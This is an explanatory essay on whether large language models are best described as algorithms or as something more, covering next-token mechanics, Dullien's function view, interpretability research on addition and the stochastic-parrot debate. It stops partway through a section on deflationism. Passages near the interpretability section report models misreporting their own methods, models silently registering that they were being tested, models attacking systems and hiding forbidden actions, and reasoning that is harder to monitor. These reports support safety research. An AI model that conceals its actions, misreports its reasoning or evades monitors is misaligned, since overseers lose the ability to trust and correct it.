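# Clever algorithm or superintelligence: how large language models are described, and why it matters

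## What the dispute is about

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on text to assign probabilities to what comes next in a passage. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People who know the technology well disagree about how to describe it. Thomas Dullien, who blogs about reverse engineering and mathematics as Halvar Flake, wrote in *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025) that an LLM is, in his mind, "just MatMul with interspersed nonlinearities". MatMul is short for matrix multiplication, and the nonlinearities are simple functions applied to the numbers between multiplications. Three months later Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a conference in Berkeley that people are dealing with "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He published the speech as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*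 (2025).

Dullien and Clark disagree less than the quotations make it seem. Dullien thinks LLMs might change the world as much as electrification did, and Clark added in a preamble that his argument doesn't depend on whether the systems are self-aware. They disagree about which description fits and how much fear is appropriate.

Others in the argument also tend to agree on the mechanism and disagree about the words. Goedecke, in *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs*, accepts that the models predict language sequences but still defends describing them in human terms. Giancotti, in *There Is Thinking and There Is Thinking and There Is Thinking*, grants that Dullien is technically correct, but takes seriously forum commenters' complaint that talk of functions is too low-level to be useful. In another exchange, Scott Cunningham described a finding that Claude's internal features for possible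 rhymes become active before the model begins the second line of a couplet, and he called this planning. The economist Brad DeLong, quoting him in *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co.* (2025), objected that LLMs are still too simple for a word like "planning" to be useful.

Governments also disagree about what to call the technology. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order keeps the old legal definition: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. That definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies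 to keep writing "artificial intelligence".

The older name, "artificial intelligence", is not obviously better. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and that it began as a marketing term in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop. Sinha (2026) goes further in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, arguing that the whole field's vocabulary distorts understanding, misdirects public concern and derails law.

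### How a language model works

Before a model can process a passage, software cuts the passage into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each has a number. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could follow. A program then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end and runs the model again. A long answer is this step many times over. The probability of a whole text of *n* tokens is the product of the probabilities at each step:

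$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The computation runs through layers of connected nodes, loosely modelled on neurons. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and a leading model has many billions of weights. Most current models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to control how much each earlier token contributes to the computation at a given point.

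A language model's weights start out more or less random, and training changes them. Suppose the training text contains the words "take this medicine with food", and the model, given the first four words, assigns "food" a probability of 0.1. The training program scores the error as the negative logarithm of that probability, about 2.3. If the model had assigned 0.5, the error would have been about 0.7. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats the process over an enormous body of text. Programmers don't set the weights by hand or enter rules of grammar or facts about medicines. Whatever leads the model to assign "food" a higher probability than "gravel" ends up spread across the weights, because it lowers the error.

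A large language model can be opaque even to people with complete access to its code. Engineers can print out every weight and still be unable to tell from them why the model gave one answer and not another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts from evidence published before December 2025, describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood.

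After this first stage, a model only continues text. Given a medical question, it may produce four more medical questions, since many web pages are lists of questions. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its answers, and on tasks where a program can check the result. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from making models larger. Some of that extra computing power goes to "reasoning" systems, which generate intermediate steps before they give a final answer.

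Post-training makes it slightly wrong to say, as people often do, that an LLM outputs whatever words are most likely to come next. The description remains true in form, since the model still produces one token at a time from a list of probabilities. But those probabilities no longer estimate what a typical writer would put next, because developers have shifted them towards answers that scored well.

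The last distinction is between a chat assistant and an agent. A chat assistant returns text to a person, who decides whether to act on it. In an agent, software connects the model's output to tools. If the model produces a search query or a command, the software runs it, feeds the result back in as new tokens and lets the model continue, often for many rounds. The same weights can serve in both, but more happens in an agent before a person looks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says agents pose heightened risks because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm.

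Few people would recognise this account. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults, and Punya Mishra reanalysed the data in *How do people think AI works?* (2026). Asked what a chatbot does when it answers, 28% chose the correct option, that it guesses the next words from learned patterns. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a prewritten script, and 6% thought a human writes each reply. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing correctly. The most common mistake was to take the LLM for a more ordinary machine than it is. Mishra suspects that this mistake leads to unwarranted trust, because a database of verified facts would deserve some trust.

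### Three questions that run together

When people argue over whether an LLM is "just an algorithm", they are usually arguing about several of these at once:

- What kind of thing is it?
- What can it do?
- How should people treat what it produces?

Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has a sore knee and asks a chat assistant whether she can take ibuprofen. The assistant correctly replies that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, and sensibly adds that she should speak to her doctor or pharmacist first.

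The model produced this answer by the process described above, drawing tokens from probabilities, and it would have produced a bad answer the same way. Sinha notes that true and fabricated statements in general come from exactly the same operation, and draws a sceptical conclusion. But the point also limits that conclusion, because naming the operation cannot tell anyone how often the answers are right. To find that out, somebody has to put many such questions to the model and check its replies against what pharmacists know.

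Suppose somebody has done so and the model scored very well. The woman still has to decide what to do tonight. She may have left out her history of ulcers or mistyped the name of a drug. She cannot check the answer herself, and a mistake could put her in hospital, whereas a call to the pharmacist takes ten minutes. A high average score is a good reason to take the reply seriously, but she can't decide whether to skip the call from the score alone. Even an assistant with a mediocre score could be useful to her if she only wants a list of things to ask.

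Knowing what kind of thing she is dealing with does not settle her decision either. Pharmacists rely with good reason on a program that warns them about dangerous drug combinations, and it is also an algorithm, though a far simpler one. Her brother-in-law has a mind, but she would be unwise to rely on him for advice about warfarin.

Equally, if she does ring the pharmacist, that isn't evidence that the model is stupid or a mere function, because careful people also get second opinions on what human doctors tell them.

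The questions are still related. Someone who knows that an LLM generates its answers, and does not necessarily look anything up, has reason to expect that it can produce a convincing reference to a study that never existed. The people in Mishra's 45% lack this useful expectation. What an LLM is gives clues about its abilities, and its abilities affect how far to rely on it, but each step needs its own evidence. If the assistant becomes an agent with access to her pharmacy account, she has to decide what it may do without asking her, as well as what to believe.

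### The claims at stake

The dispute involves four claims. Dullien complains that human terms muddle thinking and make the technology seem "mysterious, scary, and magical". Critics of such language often add that it causes practical harm, and some who defend experience over theory draw a practical conclusion from the models' opacity.

1. **Cargo-cult practice.** Magical or human-like framing encourages people to copy the outward form of a method that once worked, such as a favourite phrase in a prompt, without knowing or testing what made it work.
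2. **Fear of job loss.** The same framing makes people more afraid for their work than the facts warrant.
3. **Misplaced trust.** The same framing leads people to rely on LLMs where they should not, or to refuse help where it would be good.
4. **Expert intuition.** Because LLMs are opaque, only judgement that comes from long practice, and that its holder cannot fully put into rules, can guide their use.

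The phrase "magical or human-like" covers two different kinds of description. Magical descriptions present a system as having powers that nobody can explain, so awe replaces explanation. Anthropomorphic descriptions attribute human traits to it. Clark's "creature" does some of both. "Hallucination", the usual word for an LLM's fabrications, attributes a human trait but is hardly magical, while "Super Intelligence" sounds grand without suggesting a person. Evidence against one kind of description may not count against the other.

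People may also use human words for chatbots without having formed a belief about whether chatbots have minds. In CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, interviewees in the United States and India spoke of chatbots "thinking" and "reading" because they had no clear vocabulary for what the systems do.

The claims about cargo-cult practice, fear and trust are causal. To support them it is not enough to find people who talk about AI as a god and also trust it too much. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, found roughly that pattern. They gathered 11,790 metaphors for AI from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024, and scored each for human-likeness by having a language model compare how probable "he" or "she" would be in place of "AI" with how probable "it" would be:

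$$A=\log\frac{P(\text{he})+P(\text{she})}{P(\text{it})}$$

"AI is a teacher" scores above zero for human-likeness. The human-likeness of the metaphors rose by 34% over the period. Together with the type of metaphor and the warmth and competence it implied, human-likeness accounted for about a fifth of the variation in trust. People who described AI as a "god" or "brain" tended to trust it more, and those who called it a "thief" tended to trust it less. But participants gave their metaphor and their level of trust in the same survey, so calling AI a god may make people trust it, or people who already trust it may choose flattering comparisons. Only an experiment that varies the description and keeps the system the same can separate these explanations. Even then, greater trust is misplaced only if the system does not deserve it.

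Some of the fear of job loss may be accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no effect on overall employment in the early evidence, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. A young copywriter could therefore worry about this without believing a myth about AI. Polls from June 2026, reported by Good Morning America, found that 37% of adults under 30 expected AI to affect them negatively, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over. In Mishra's data, the youngest adults were also the most likely to know that chatbots learn from huge amounts of text. Together, these results are only a hint that fear does not come mainly from not knowing how chatbots work, because they come from different surveys and the poll question was not limited to jobs.

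The claim about expert intuition starts from a real problem, the opacity of LLMs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a further problem, the "evaluation gap", which means that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. If neither theory nor testing is enough, practised judgement is an obvious place to turn. The claim is weak where it says "only", because the woman with the sore knee can follow a rule such as "check any advice about medicines with a pharmacist" without long practice with LLMs.

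Experience changes how people see these systems, though not always in the direction either camp would expect. In *Digital Dogs in Hats*, Jon Minton, a heavy user of advanced models and agents, reports that he assumes more agency in them than casual users do but also humanises them less. This is one person's account of how he thinks of the systems, and it cannot on its own establish whether experience has made him better at telling good answers from bad ones.

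## In what sense a language model is an algorithm

An algorithm is a procedure exact enough for a person or machine to carry out step by step without using judgement. People who call an LLM "just an algorithm" may mean any of three things, and engineers understand some of them far better than others.

Someone who calls a language model an algorithm may mean the training procedure. People wrote that procedure, and its core is a short loop of prediction and correction. A working version for a small model fits in a few hundred lines of code. A large developer's version is far longer, partly because it has to divide the work among thousands of chips, but the developer's engineers can still explain what the parts are for.

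People who call a language model an algorithm may mean the arithmetic that turns a text into probabilities for the next token. People designed this arithmetic, and its rules are the same for every text. Engineers call one run of it a forward pass. A model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions per token. A person could do each step on paper, but at one per second would take about 500 years to reach the next token.

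People who call a language model an algorithm may instead mean the procedures it learned in training. Trained models can add numbers and find rhymes, though neither the training code nor the code for the forward pass contains a method for doing so, which means the methods must be in the weights. Nobody wrote these procedures, and they are the part of the model that is hard to understand.

An LLM is a little like a player piano. The piano's mechanism is the same for every tune, and a technician can explain every lever in it, but the tune is in the holes in the paper roll. An LLM's equivalent of the roll is its weights, which no one wrote by hand. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares training with evolution, which has simple basic principles and very intricate products. The paper comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude.

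The claim that a language model is "only an algorithm" is true of the training procedure and the forward pass. Some people also use it to suggest that somebody knows how the model arrives at its answers. That suggestion is about the procedures the model learned in training, and it is mostly false.

### One step, with numbers

Suppose the text so far is "take this medicine with", and only three tokens are in the running: "food", "water" and "milk". The forward pass ends by giving every token a score, which engineers call a logit. Let the scores here be 2, 1 and 0. A score can be any number, including a negative one, so the program has to convert the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

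$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here *e*² is about 7.39, *e*¹ is about 2.72 and *e*⁰ is 1, so the total is about 11.11. Dividing each number by that total gives probabilities of about 0.67 for "food", 0.24 for "water" and 0.09 for "milk". The program then draws one at random with those probabilities, so about 67 in a hundred runs would continue with "food".

Adding one point to a token's score multiplies its odds relative to any other token by about 2.7. Small increases compound, so ten increases of half a point each multiply the odds by about 148. Because *e* to any power is positive, the formula never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, although many systems discard the least likely tokens before drawing one.

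Suppose the draw gives "food", and the model runs again on the longer text. If "or" then has a probability of 0.2, and "milk" after that has a probability of 0.5, the probability of the whole continuation "food or milk" is 0.67 × 0.2 × 0.5, which is about 0.07.

Multiplying in this way makes any particular long text very improbable. At 0.67 per token, a specific 100-token reply has a probability of about 4 in a billion billion. This is true of both excellent and terrible replies, because either can be worded in so many ways. The probability of a single harmful text therefore gives almost no indication of how often a model does harm. Calculating that would require adding up the probabilities of all the harmful texts.

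### Dullien's function view

That sum is at the centre of Dullien's argument in *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs*, which he posted in July 2025. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A text is a path. Each token corresponds to a point in a space of many dimensions, so a text traces a line from point to point. Dullien compares it to the video game Snake, with the tail disappearing once the text exceeds the longest length the model can take in.
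2. An LLM is a function on these paths. Given the path so far, it assigns probabilities to the next point. If someone also fixes the random numbers for the draw, the whole system maps paths to paths, $(\mathbb{R}^n)^c \to (\mathbb{R}^n)^c$, where *n* is the number of dimensions and *c* is the maximum length.
3. Training fits the function to human writing, and people have written many things that developers don't want it to produce. Developers cannot state mathematically which paths to avoid, so they supply examples and counterexamples and nudge the function away from the bad ones.
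4. Safety therefore means being able to calculate, and to limit, the probability that the function generates undesirable sequences.
5. Concepts such as ethics, values, goals and consciousness do not apply to functions.
6. Using these concepts anyway muddles people's thinking about how to build, use and monitor LLMs.

Dullien concludes that people should talk about functions that generate sequences, and about prompts that change the probabilities.

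The first two steps describe the forward pass in geometrical terms, and they are correct. The fourth is the most useful. If *U* is the set of undesirable replies, *p* is the prompt and ε is the risk that people are willing to accept, a safe model is one for which

$$P(U\mid p)=\sum_{x\in U}P(x\mid p)\le\varepsilon$$

Dullien would like engineers to be able to state that a given model produces an undesirable sequence once in every *N* runs. He admits that nobody can do this today. Calculating *P*(*x* | *p*) for one text is easy, since it takes only the multiplication above. The trouble is the number of texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 possibilities at each position, so the number of texts of length 100 is

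$$(10^5)^{100}=10^{500}$$

A text of 100 tokens is only a short paragraph. A computer that had checked a billion billion such texts every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10³⁶ of them.

A tester can avoid the counting problem by sampling. Instead of examining every text, she can run the model many times and count the bad replies. If she sees none in 3 million independent runs, she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in a million. That figure holds only for prompts like the ones she used. Even then, a service that answered a billion such prompts a day could still produce a thousand bad replies.

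Some users will also look for prompts unlike hers. Dullien himself points out that for any undesirable sequence short enough to fit in the context, someone can choose the context that makes it most probable. Often, asking the model to repeat the sequence would be enough. A limit that had to hold for every possible prompt would therefore be nearly useless, and a limit for typical prompts wouldn't cover those written by people trying to cause trouble.

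There is also no definition of *U*. Developers have only examples, which don't determine whether a new text belongs in it. A command that deletes a folder is routine on a test machine and disastrous on a hospital's server, though the tokens are identical. Dullien allows for this by including sequences that lead to bad results when people or other computer systems interpret them. But then whether a text belongs in *U* depends on where it ends up, which a list of texts can't specify. The tester could train a second model on examples to sort good replies from bad ones. She would then have a limit on the replies that the second model flags, but it might miss some bad ones.

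Dullien's formula is still useful because, unlike "make the model have good values", it specifies what a guarantee would consist of. But it doesn't make that guarantee any easier to achieve.

His fifth step is much weaker. To say that an LLM is a function does not show that words like "goal" fail to apply to it, because a physicist could describe a brain in the same way. Let *x* be the complete physical state of a brain at one moment and *s* the signals reaching it from outside. If the brain obeys physical laws, some function *F* gives its state a moment later:

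$$x_{t+1}=F(x_t,s_t)$$

Nobody could write *F* down, because it would have an enormous number of variables. If physics involves chance, *F* would give probabilities for the next state, much as an LLM does for the next token. *F* need not be linear, and an LLM isn't either. If being a function ruled out having values, people would not have values.

Dullien had already heard a similar objection, that a brain is "just some proteins and currents", and he wrote the post partly to answer it. He argues that humans differ dramatically from his mapping. Hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped them, they take in vast amounts of information through their senses, and their thinking involves hormones and constant monitoring of energy levels. These differences are real and may be good reasons to doubt that an LLM fears anything, but they are facts about how a particular function arose and what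 it does. They don't follow from its being a function, so someone has to make the case separately for fear, goals and values. Whether such words help people predict what a model will do is another question.

He also points out that he can calculate the probability that an LLM will produce a given sentence, but cannot begin to do so for a person. This is true, but it is a fact about what people can measure. If neuroscientists scanned a woman's brain completely enough to calculate the probability of her next sentence, she would still have her values.

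Dullien also says that asking whether an LLM might "wake up" is as bewildering to him as asking the same about a weather simulation. But meteorologists wrote the simulation's equations, and they know which number in the program stands for the pressure over Lyon. No one assigned meanings to the numbers inside an LLM, so researchers have to find out by experiment what they stand for, if anything.

### Addition from the inside

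This work is called interpretability research. Researchers have often studied addition, because the right answers are undisputed and there are several known ways to reach them. A model might have memorised the sums in its training text or learned something like the column method taught in school, and nobody knew which until researchers looked inside.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked inside four models that are small or old by today's standards, including Meta's Llama 3 and GPT-J, from 2021. They gave each model problems such as "226 − 68 =" and had it answer immediately in a single token, with no written working. To find out which parts of the model mattered, they used a method called activation patching. They first ran the model on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded its internal activity. Then they ran the original problem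 again, replacing one part's activity with the recorded version. If the right answer became much less probable, that part was important for producing it.

The researchers concentrated on the smaller Llama model, which has 8 billion weights. The parts they identified accounted for 96% of its performance on these problems. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough, roughly 1.5% of the neurons in each. The researchers could match 91% of these important neurons to a simple pattern. One neuron became active in subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when it fell within a certain range.

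No single neuron of this kind can work out that 226 − 68 is 158, but each one that applies adds a little to the score of 158. Because the formula turns added points into multiplied odds, these small additions can make the right answer much more likely than the others. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb. To test the idea, they switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems that fitted the pattern, and by less on other problems. When they switched off neurons for several patterns that matched a particular problem, accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons for unrelated patterns.

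The title of their paper uses "algorithm" in a narrower sense than most people do, to mean a general method, like column subtraction, that works for all numbers. The model still does arithmetic by a fixed procedure, because the forward pass is one, but a programmer would not have chosen that procedure, and it sometimes gives wrong answers. These errors did not come from a shortage of rules, since the problems the model got wrong had, on average, more matching neurons than the ones it got right. Together, though, those neurons pushed slightly less strongly toward the right answer.

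The researchers named the patterns themselves, and they acknowledge that people tend to impose their own categories on a model. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), from a few months later, gives a different picture of one of the same models, GPT-J. According to the paper, GPT-J represents each number as a point on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. A number's position along the helix depends on its size, and its position around the coil depends on properties that repeat, such as the last digit, which repeats every ten numbers. The model adds by combining two helices into a third. The last digits add like hours on a ten-hour clock, where moving 6 hours on from 0 and then 9 more ends at 5, the last digit of 15.

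Both accounts may be partly right. The heuristic neurons could be picking up patterns that the helix makes available, and Nikankin and colleagues had already argued that an earlier finding about repeating patterns captured only part of a more complicated mechanism. But *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (April 2026) still described a unified understanding of how LLMs do arithmetic as an open problem. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (May 2026) then reported that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition even for cyclic concepts, where a method that wraps around might seem more natural.

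Lindsey and colleagues studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. A single neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute that imitates the neurons with 30 million components called features, many of which respond to something people can name. They then traced which features influenced which others on a particular prompt, and tested the result by turning features up or down in the original model.

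Researchers found that a language model used two sets of features in parallel to add 36 and 59. One set estimated the sum, with features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other set dealt only with the last digits and worked like an entry in a table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number close to 92 that ends in 5.

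They then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. They traced the sum again within this conversation and found the same features as before.

A model's explanation of how it adds can differ from its actual method because it learns the two separately. Training text contains many explanations of how people add, and the model can learn to imitate them. It learns to add as training adjusts its weights to make the right digits more probable. Nothing in training requires the explanation to match the method, so asking a model how it reached an answer is a poor way to find out. Working that the model writes *before* the answer is a better guide, because those tokens become part of the input to later forward passes and can affect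 the result. But Lindsey and colleagues also found cases where written reasoning did not match what the model was doing.

The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't pose a sum. It was active in a list of astronomical observations, where a measurement began at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. It was also active in academic references, such as one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of publication is 1959 plus the volume number, in this case 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

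DeLong's description of LLMs fits these results only in part. *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co* calls them "kernel-smoother functions", after a statistical method that estimates an unknown value by averaging the known values around it, giving the nearest ones the most weight. The approximate half of Claude's addition looks a bit like that. The last-digit half does only if a reference to *Polymer* counts as near a column of astronomical timings. The two may be near each other inside the model, but then the learned procedures determine what is near to what, and the label leaves out those procedures, which most needed explaining.

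### How much remains opaque

If people understood a model's learned procedures well enough, they could put a limit on its errors without listing every text. Nobody tests column addition by trying every pair of numbers, because a short proof covers them all. There is no such proof for a bag of heuristics, so someone has to measure how often it fails. The same goes for Dullien's sum over undesirable texts. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on a given prompt and see what it does, but they have no reliable way to know what it would do with prompts that nobody has run.

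Addition is also about the easiest case. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published explanations of the successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. One limitation is that their substitute imitates the model's neurons but copies its attention. When they studied how the model finds the opposite of "small" in French, one crucial step seemed to run through attention, where their method could not trace it.

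A neat explanation may also be wrong. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard statistics of the time picked out regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn of the same danger in the study of neural networks. They cite popular interpretability methods that produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Some of these methods intervene on the network, so intervening doesn't guarantee a correct explanation either. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and to say how uncertain it is. The *Polymer* result is less open to this worry than most, because the researchers predicted which digit should appear, and it did.

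Some researchers are more hopeful. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, November 2026) summarises new work by the interpretability company Goodfire, which argues that neurons are easier to interpret than people had assumed. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, most neurons seemed to have a single describable role, and automatically written descriptions helped predict when neurons would be active. The pseudonymous blogger thinks at least some of this should carry over to the leading companies' models, but notes that outsiders cannot check because the companies do not publish the designs.

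Another approach tries to translate the model's internal state into English instead of tracing each step. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the model under study. One copy receives a list of numbers from inside the model and writes a description of it. The other is trained to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train the two together, rewarding descriptions that make the numbers easier to recover. When Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases where the model seemed to register that it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output.

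The training rewards accurate reconstruction, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that it does not directly reward true or even readable descriptions. They used other methods to check the cases from the examination. A reader of such a description also relies on one language model to explain another, which is useful in practice but does not give the reader the kind of understanding an engineer has of the forward pass.

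The large companies' research groups have changed their aims to match. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Jack Lindsey, who led the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). Lindsey wrote that the team had long aimed mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them down into parts that people can interpret. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

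This is a change of priorities, and Lindsey does not claim that full understanding is impossible. Part of the reason is urgency. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions their developers had forbidden, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models at the time. Written reasoning, which used to be the easiest thing to check, is becoming a less dependable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

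## Whether being an algorithm limits what a model can do

Many people who have never looked inside a language model are sure they know what it cannot do. Their argument usually runs like this:

1. An LLM only predicts the next token.
2. Nothing that only predicts the next token can reason, discover or understand.
3. So an LLM cannot reason, discover or understand.

Public debate is mostly about whether LLMs only predict tokens. The inference that this would limit what they can do gets less attention, though it is the weaker part of the argument.

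### The stochastic parrot

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the argument its best-known image, the "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means involving chance. They define a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training text, using information about which pieces tend to go together, "but without any reference to meaning".

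"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, but that training text contains only the forms and nobody shares thoughts with the model during training. The paper concludes that the model's output cannot rest on an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind. According to the paper, readers find the output coherent because they habitually look for intentions behind fluent language.

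"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" discusses BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which came before today's assistants. Most of the paper is about other subjects, including the energy and money that large models use, the prejudices in their training text, and the research effort they draw away from other methods. It also describes harm from mistakes that read fluently, such as when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

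Bender and colleagues had seen language models set records on tests of language understanding, and they asked what anyone had learned if a system could "cheat its way through". They did not predict that the models would do badly on such tests, so a high score alone can't refute their argument. People who cite the "stochastic parrot" to show that LLMs will never manage some task are adding a claim of their own.

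Other claims in the paper can be tested. If a model only stitched together sequences it had seen, the entry for 6 plus 9 inside Claude 3.5 Haiku should not also have helped it work out when volumes of the journal *Polymer* were published. Researchers can also test the claim that a language model's text cannot rest on any model of the world, by looking inside the language model.

### What "next-token predictor" rules out

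The journalist Kelsey Piper calls the claim that language models are parrots "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for statements that are rarely technically false but always mislead. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), she typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, a pure text predictor without any post-training, and it continued with invented history about a president who resigned under fire. ChatGPT or Claude would answer the question. Piper concludes that next-token prediction is an early stage in making these systems and a poor description of the result.

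A reader replied that LLMs are next-token predictors at every stage, and that post-training shifts the probabilities but almost all the information comes from the original model. The reader's account of the mechanism is the better one.

However, that mechanism rules out very little. For any process that produces text, some set of next-token probabilities would produce the same texts equally often. If a mathematician answered every question correctly in writing, a table that always gave her next word a probability of 1 would reproduce her answers exactly. Any ability that shows up in writing is therefore compatible with producing one token at a time, but it is an open question whether training can find weights that give a model that ability.

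One real limit is that a model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic per token, so some problems are too big to solve in a single step. Reasoning systems get around this by writing intermediate steps, because each extra token adds another forward pass. The number of steps they can write is still finite, as it is for a person working on paper.

Another common argument is that a model trained on human writing cannot become cleverer than the people who wrote it. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), from the newsletter AGI Friday, answers that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose doctors record cases of a new disease they don't understand, noting for example that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later had a fever. To predict the fever from the cough reliably, a model would need something like a theory of the disease.

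A textbook author can multiply the primes 6,841 and 7,919 and print "54,173,879 = 6,841 × 7,919". The author needed only one multiplication, but a model that has to predict what follows the equals sign must find the factors. So the ability of the people who wrote the training text doesn't limit what training rewards. The model still may not learn to factorise, and may instead produce numbers that only look plausible.

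In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) ask why people who say an LLM just predicts tokens don't go further and say it just crunches numbers. They think people stop at prediction because developers optimised the number-crunching for it. But developers then optimise the predictor for answering questions and giving advice, so by the same reasoning it becomes a question-answerer. The philosophers compare it to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers redesigned it for children. WD-40 is still a water displacer on their account, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers didn't rework it for that purpose.

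This settles what to call an LLM, but the name doesn't change what it can do. Another of their points is stronger. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and a model trained to give baking advice both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why the baseball model can't give useful advice on whisking eggs.

### Alexander's argument from levels

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave Piper's commenters a longer answer. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Alexander (2026) argues that the commenters confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does.

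He applies the same description to people. Evolution selected human beings for surviving and reproducing. The genome could not hold everything useful, so evolution produced brains that learn from experience. According to a theory called predictive coding, brains learn largely by predicting the next sensation and adjusting when the prediction is wrong. A child learns addition partly because it helps her predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Yet a person doing a sum thinks about steps such as carrying the one, not about reproduction or prediction.

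In this comparison, an AI company corresponds to evolution, and next-token prediction corresponds to sensory prediction. In both cases, learning to predict produced methods that operate at a lower level. Alexander's example is research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude tracks its position in the line using spiral-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, and rotates them to make comparisons. Predicting a line break is next-token prediction, but that term doesn't describe how Claude does it.

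A deflationist, someone who denies that any mental terms apply to LLMs, can reasonably reply that brains predict sensations from a world they can act on, whereas an LLM learns mostly from text about that world. Alexander himself calls the parallel very close but not exact. If this difference matters, though, the deflationist's argument depends on it rather than on the fact that LLMs are trained to predict, and someone would still have to show which abilities need sensation. Alexander's comparison cannot show that LLMs think, but for anyone who accepts the theory about brains, it does show that being shaped by prediction doesn't prove that they don't. For those who reject the theory, the evolutionary half of the comparison supports the same conclusion.

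### Arguing from failures

In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues divide the deflationists' arguments into two strategies and side with inflationism, the view that at least some mental terms apply to LLMs. Two of the four philosophers work at Google, which sells LLMs.

The robustness strategy starts from a model's mistakes:

1. If a model has some cognitive capability, it should perform robustly on every type of task for which that capability is enough.
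2. The model fails at some task of that type.
3. So people should be less confident that it has the capability, which no longer best explains its successes.

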